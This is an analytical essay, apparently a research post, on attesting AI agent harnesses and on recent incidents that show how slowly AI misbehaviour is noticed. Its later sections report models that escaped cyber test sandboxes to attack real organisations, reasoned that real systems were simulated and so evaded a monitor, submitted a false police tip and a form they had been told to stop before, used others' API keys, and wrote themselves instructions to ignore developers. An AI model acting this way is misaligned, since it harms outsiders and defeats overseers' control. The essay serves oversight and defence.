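Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires an attested harness for general API access. Anthropic's *Authentication* lists an ordinary API key as one of three ways to use the API, and OpenAI also accepts ordinary API keys.

One of Anthropic's other methods does use attestation, through Apple's App Attest service. Each installation of an iPhone or Mac app proves that it is an unmodified build of an app the customer has registered, and Anthropic then issues a token that lasts an hour. This resembles the construction above, but the customer chooses which app to register, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention a review of the app's safeguards. This method mainly protects customers, whose apps no longer have to contain an API key that someone could copy and use at the customers' expense.

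The remaining method is Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*. The customer's identity system signs a short-lived token for a program, and Anthropic exchanges it for temporary access. OpenAI's feature of the same name works similarly. The token identifies the program's role in the customer's organisation, such as "cleanup agent on the production network", but doesn't prove what code the program contains.

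A customer could add that proof itself. Both companies accept tokens in the format of SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs identities. A framework from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, suggests issuing SPIFFE identities only to machines that currently pass attestation. A bank that did this could prevent its staff from running an unapproved harness under the production identity. But the bank's system would check the attestation and the provider would receive only a token, so the provider would have to trust that the bank had made the check.

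### Settings, plug-ins and generated code

Claude Code is the same program whether or not the customer has switched off its permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start without them, so a provider that checked only m would learn very little about supervision. The construction therefore includes settings, but a list of approved hashes wouldn't work well because twenty yes-or-no settings have more than a million combinations, each with a different hash.

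It would be better to build the important rules into the measured program. An approved harness could be written so that it won't start with its monitor off and reports each of its other settings separately. The provider would have reason to believe the report because it would know which code produced it.

Plug-ins cause a similar problem because a customer can add them later. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still acquire tools silently. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design that checks the model, an approved set of tools and a hash of the system prompt against recorded values before the agent runs. The paper tests this only in a simulation, where the check ran once, as a request entered the system. If tools could be added during a job, the harness would have to repeat the check or refuse the additions.

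Agents also write and run code. The MITRE framework, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), warns that measurements of files may miss code that a program loads or generates while it runs, especially in languages such as Python. Jin and colleagues identify a more serious risk, that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the TEE might get around the guardrail there. They suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. That would suit a customer-service bot, but a coding agent has to run commands, so its shell would have to be in a separate environment from the monitor.

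### Tools outside the TEE

The directory `/data/builds` is on the production server, which in most designs would be outside the harness's TEE. The TEE would protect the program that sends the deletion command, but not the server that carries it out.

The inputs to the monitor's decision come from outside too. Suppose an approved harness allows the deletion only if the company's backup system reports that a backup has finished. If someone had connected the harness to a test system by mistake, and that system reported "finished", the harness would delete the company's only copy and sign an accurate record of the report it received. Tsyrulnikov states that a receipt covers only what the signing program observed.

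An independent tool owner could sign its own results, as suggested for MCP servers in the previous section. The customer could also run the production server in a TEE and attest it separately, though this would mean moving a working system onto hardware that supports TEEs.

Attestation helps most when the customer is honest but careless. If an engineer deploys an old harness without a monitor, the provider can detect this before sending any tool calls. Attestation helps less against misuse. An attacker who has to use an approved harness can't simply switch off its monitor, as they could with an ordinary harness. But they still control the machines that the tools connect to, and can act on the model's text outside the harness. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly notes that a TEE faithfully executes whatever code it receives, and that attestation can't show that an agent's intent is legitimate.

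### Changes after the harness starts

The measurement m normally describes the program as it was at startup. If an attacker later takes over the running harness through a software flaw, m stays the same. A fresh challenge may not reveal the takeover, because the hardware would sign the old measurement with the new challenge.

Spina and colleagues propose continuous attestation to deal with this. Their framework, published in May 2026 as a draft for public review, has three layers of evidence:

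- The platform layer covers the hardware, its firmware and how the machine started.
- The image layer covers the operating system, containers and other software that the operator meant to load. It can include a hash of each guardrail's configuration file.
- The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards, including changes to the core of the operating system, new processes and network connections.

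By default, the framework repeats the runtime checks every 60 seconds. Software inside or next to the TEE compares the evidence with an approved baseline and publishes a signed verdict of pass, alert or fail. The provider could therefore learn that a harness had failed the checks without receiving details of the customer's system, and could then refuse to renew the credential or cancel it at once.

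An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make about 12 in the minute between checks. The runtime checks may also suit agents poorly, because they treat an unexpected shell or network connection as a sign of an attack. A coding agent routinely opens shells and connects to new addresses, so the customer would have to permit a wide range of behaviour, and an attacker who stayed within that range wouldn't trigger an alarm.

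### Updates

Legitimate updates change m, so the provider has to approve each new build before customers install it. Harnesses change often. Anthropic's gateway documentation mentions at least ten Claude Code releases, from 2.1.121 to 2.1.314, that changed what the client sends or how it responds to errors.

Suppose a harness has two releases a week, each for three types of machine, and the provider accepts any release from the last three months. The provider's list then contains about 78 measurements for that harness, and nearly 4,000 for 50 such harnesses. Software could manage a list that long, but reviewing 300 new builds a week carefully enough to justify approving them would be much harder.

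Security fixes make it hard to decide when to stop accepting an old build. If the provider removes a flawed build from its list right away, every agent that uses it loses access within 15 minutes, possibly in the middle of urgent work. Allowing a week for updates avoids this, but the provider then keeps accepting a build it knows is flawed. A reasonable compromise might be to limit the old build to read-only tools, as long as the flaw doesn't let someone bypass that limit.

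### Flaws in the hardware and in approved code

All of this depends on the TEE being secure. According to Tsyrulnikov, a hardware vulnerability, a firmware bug or a compromised supply chain would void every guarantee a receipt gives about the TEE. The draft tells verifiers to reject TEEs in debug mode and, in production, those with outdated or revoked firmware. But it doesn't define a way to revoke compromised platforms, so the provider would need its own.

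A verifier can also check too little. On Intel's TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, a receipt must contain values that identify the platform, but the values that identify the application are optional. If the provider forgot to require the application values, it could confirm that a genuine TEE was running without learning which harness was inside.

The value of an attestation depends partly on who has physical control of the hardware. On a rented cloud server, the cloud company does, so a provider that is suspicious of the customer has to rely more on that company than on the customer. On a server in the customer's own building, the customer could physically tamper with the machine. An attestation from a cloud TEE is therefore probably better evidence about an untrusted customer, even though the provider has to trust one more company.

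An approved program can have flaws too. A full harness contains a user interface, file handling, plug-in support and much other code unrelated to monitoring, so it is far too large to meet Anderson's size requirement for a reference monitor. The provider could instead approve a small gate that only holds the API credential, runs the monitor and forwards permitted tool calls. The rest of the harness would stay outside the TEE, where the customer could update it freely. This design is close to the wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail. The provider would learn less about how the harness builds its prompts, but could have more confidence in the part that blocks actions.

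### Cost and laptops

The extra $132 a month for the server in the Proof-of-Guardrail test is small for a company that uses agents heavily, though a hobbyist might find it prohibitive. At Claude Fable 5's launch price, the same money would buy about 66 requests with 200,000 tokens of uncached history. A company that already runs large servers would pay less extra, because the test used a very small server as its baseline.

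Many coding agents run on a developer's laptop, which can't run AWS's enclaves. The nearest existing option is App Attest, which Apple supports on Macs from macOS 27. Apple doesn't support it for every type of app, so a harness that runs in a terminal might not qualify. Anthropic's documentation describes using App Attest through a software package that is still in beta.

The customer could move the harness to a cloud TEE and use the laptop to display the results. But then the files would have to move too, or the harness would have to edit them remotely on the laptop, outside the TEE.

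### The effect on independent harnesses

A provider that also makes a harness would decide which competing harnesses to approve. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic in April of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) notes that Steinberger was working at OpenAI by then. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered that Claude subscriptions weren't built for such heavy use. Cherny had also contributed code that made OpenClaw cheaper to run.

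Whichever account is fairer, customers with API keys could go on using OpenClaw, but if attestation became compulsory, a provider could exclude a rival harness from the API altogether. Harness makers have some reason to worry. VentureBeat reports that in June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf got less than a week's notice before losing nearly all its direct access to some Claude models.

Attestation is also less useful for closed-source harnesses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that attestation ties a statement to a specific piece of code, which means little to a verifier who doesn't know what that code does. A small company may not want to show its source code to a provider that sells a competing product. The survey suggests that a language model inside a TEE could inspect the code and publish only a score. That would keep the code private, but the model could miss a flaw, and few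 providers would want to rely on its score alone.

A small open-source gate would help here as well. If several harness makers used the same gate, an independent body could review it once, and none of the makers would have to reveal the rest of their software. The provider could also keep attestation optional, for example by offering attested customers looser limits on security work while everyone else, including independent developers, kept using ordinary API keys. But if attestation unlocked enough features, it could become a requirement in practice.

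## What recent incidents show about who notices

Even if a provider could confirm that a customer's harness contains a monitor, someone would still have to read its alerts and act on them. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are probably the best public evidence of how well this works. In the most serious ones, Anthropic already had transcripts that showed the problem but didn't find them for months.

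### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. Two days later, Anthropic started looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Within a day, the company found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

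The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A partner, Irregular, provided the test environment. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses on released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It controlled only part of the setup, but it could read the commands, the tool results and the models' full reasoning.

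The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Model | How its reasoning described the systems it attacked | What ended or limited the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Nobody intervened, and the model carried on after recognising that the company was real |
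| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | A public software registry removed the model's malicious package after about an hour, but the model still got into a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet, until late in the run | The model stopped once it concluded that its target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the approved exercise | The run used up its computing budget, according to SecurityWeek |

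No monitor at Anthropic or Irregular ended any of these runs. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm could have prevented much of the harm.

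Members of Congress criticised the delay in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, pointing out that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Without that disclosure, the delay might well have been longer.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about all four, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

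### How the false belief looked in the transcripts

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Its main stated reasons were that it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (organisations that vouch for websites' identities) securing its connections and that the systems' clocks showed 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

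The transcripts from the incident contained plenty of evidence that the systems were real, unlike the earlier example of the container and the production server, where the transcripts were identical and no monitor could have told the two apart. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single tool results from the incident without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to read the results as coming from a real system.

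In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

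Much of the evidence for the change came from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the information they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued its attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to information about permission, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

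Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated.

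In this case, a monitor did worse when it had access to the model's full reasoning. A provider should probably have at least one monitor that judges the agent's actions without reading its explanations, as auto mode does. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it deployed them after the incidents, and success on known cases is weaker evidence that they will catch new ones.

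### What Anthropic asked of its partners

On 31 August, Anthropic announced changes to its own tests and a set of practices for outside organisations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

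It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

- Run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside the sandbox. The partner should verify this setup before every evaluation.
- Before testing starts, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. A model that can't complete a task is more likely to look for one outside the permitted area.
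- State in every prompt what is in and out of scope. Boundaries should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor should know the scope of the exercise, and if a run goes beyond it, should alert a person and end the run.

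These practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber tests in its own harness, sandbox or agent. Several of them require access to the harness or the machines around it, since Anthropic can't tell from the API whether a sandbox is sealed. The partner's monitor also needs the model's thinking, and it would have less to check if the partner received only the summaries ordinary customers get.

The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Fable 5. That seems reasonable for hacking, since Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents. The classifiers help less when an agent exceeds its instructions in ways unrelated to hacking. Anthropic is also preparing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards.

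In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own cybersecurity tests. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, and the institute reported the incident itself on 4 August. Such a test couldn't have used a sealed sandbox, so safety would have depended on clear limits and a monitor able to stop the run.

### A false police tip from Anthropic's own tests

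At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

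This was Anthropic's own automated test, so Anthropic could have checked every action before it took effect. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. The police called the delay unacceptable. They learned of the tip only from Anthropic and then found it in the website's records, as Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so an ordinary spam filter had prevented the harm long before anyone knew that an AI model was involved.

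A monitor that compared actions with instructions might have let the tip through, because the instructions didn't forbid it. Such a monitor would have had a better chance of catching another case, in which Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a government website after Anthropic had told it to stop before submitting.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both cases, along with others in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, accessed data that required a token or fee, or got around limits in its web-access tool. The company considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. Its search of 481 million transcripts, which it had reported on 9 September, hadn't found the false tip. The tip may not have been among those transcripts, or the search may have excluded it as too minor.

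Anthropic ended the test that produced the tip and restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. When it tried its new detection tools on the reported cases, they blocked all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. As with the earlier incidents, the company already knew about these cases when it tested the tools.

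OpenAI has also taken days or weeks to notice incidents in its own systems. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, a Romanian news report, describes an internal model that used other people's exposed API keys while looking for revenue data. OpenAI discovered this after ten days. OpenAI took 22 days to discover that another model had written instructions into its own working summaries, including one for its next instance to ignore the developer's messages.

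A company that runs both the model and the harness can still take weeks or months to notice a problem. It can inspect everything, but its agents produce far more than its staff can read, and automated reviews find only what someone has set them to look for.

### Misuse that the provider noticed

In cases of misuse, the provider has to rely mainly on API traffic. According to The Blaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated, and uncovered an espionage campaign by attackers with suspected links to China. The attackers used their own framework to have Claude carry out much of the work. Anthropic stopped the campaign and described it publicly in November.

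*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers operations that Anthropic's threat-intelligence team identified and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, work in the same way. The cases below show what its investigators could piece together without controlling the harness.

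| Operation | What the attackers ran | What Anthropic connected |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Custom workflows driven partly by Claude Code skills | Planning, reconnaissance and attacks aimed at more than 20 organisations |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Teams of agents that kept records between sessions | Parallel projects with shared tools and infrastructure, aimed at about 50 organisations |
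| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Separate tools and workflows | Groups that seemed unrelated but had similar methods and aims |
| Russian-speaking criminal group | Custom workflows and an open-source testing platform | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure |
| French-speaking hacktivist | A framework that managed several agents | A month-long campaign that ran entirely on stolen API keys |

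Claude Code's role in the first operation is a reminder that a provider-built harness doesn't protect the provider when an attacker configures it.

Cross-account evidence was most useful in the ShinyHunters case. Each group of accounts could have belonged to a separate criminal with separate tools, but Anthropic recognised them as parts of one operation by comparing their actions and goals. The provider needs records to make this comparison, though Anthropic's 30-day retention rule doesn't cover the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models involved in these cases.

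Anthropic's accounts are surprisingly detailed for a company outside the harness. For example, Anthropic reports that the hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform. The attackers could have falsified the tool results that the model received, but their agents needed real ones to work. Some details may also have come from victims or other companies. Anthropic says when it has only the attackers' word, as with the operators who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control customers' electric-car chargers.

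Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. One ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In another intrusion linked to the group, the attackers needed only about three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. Suspending the account would cut off the customer as well as the attacker, so the provider and the key's owner need a quick way to replace a key without stopping the customer's own agents.

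Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period, apart from one case of distillation, and partly credits their safeguards. The safeguards probably helped, but Fable 5 launched only partway through the period, and Anthropic published only the most notable cases of misuse.

### How representative the cases are

Somebody detected every case here, so the delays leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Suppose a company finds 40 of 100 incidents after an average of 30 days and never finds the other 60. It would report an average delay of 30 days, and that figure wouldn't show that it had missed most of the incidents.

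The published cases are also a small part of those under investigation. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in September, many not yet public. Most had caused no known harm. Some came from tests that tried to make models misbehave, and the count includes failed attempts, so the total can't be compared directly with the number of published cases.

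METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and was deceptive, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. This is mildly encouraging, though an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in the list.

Most of the accounts also come from the company whose model was involved. Anthropic published facts that embarrassed it and corrected its July explanation, which makes its account more believable. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with wide access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. But Anthropic chose which transcripts to search and how severe a case had to be to count.

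In the tests, unlike in ordinary use, Anthropic had turned off safeguards, told the models to attack something, and run the exercises many thousands of times. It considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

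An ordinary customer is unlikely to search 141,006 old transcripts, and if it has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, its provider may have none to search. But the customer may not need transcripts to notice damage to its own systems. If an agent deleted `/data/builds`, the customer would probably find out when its next release failed. Damage to outsiders is easier to miss. Neither the Philadelphia police nor the two companies that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.
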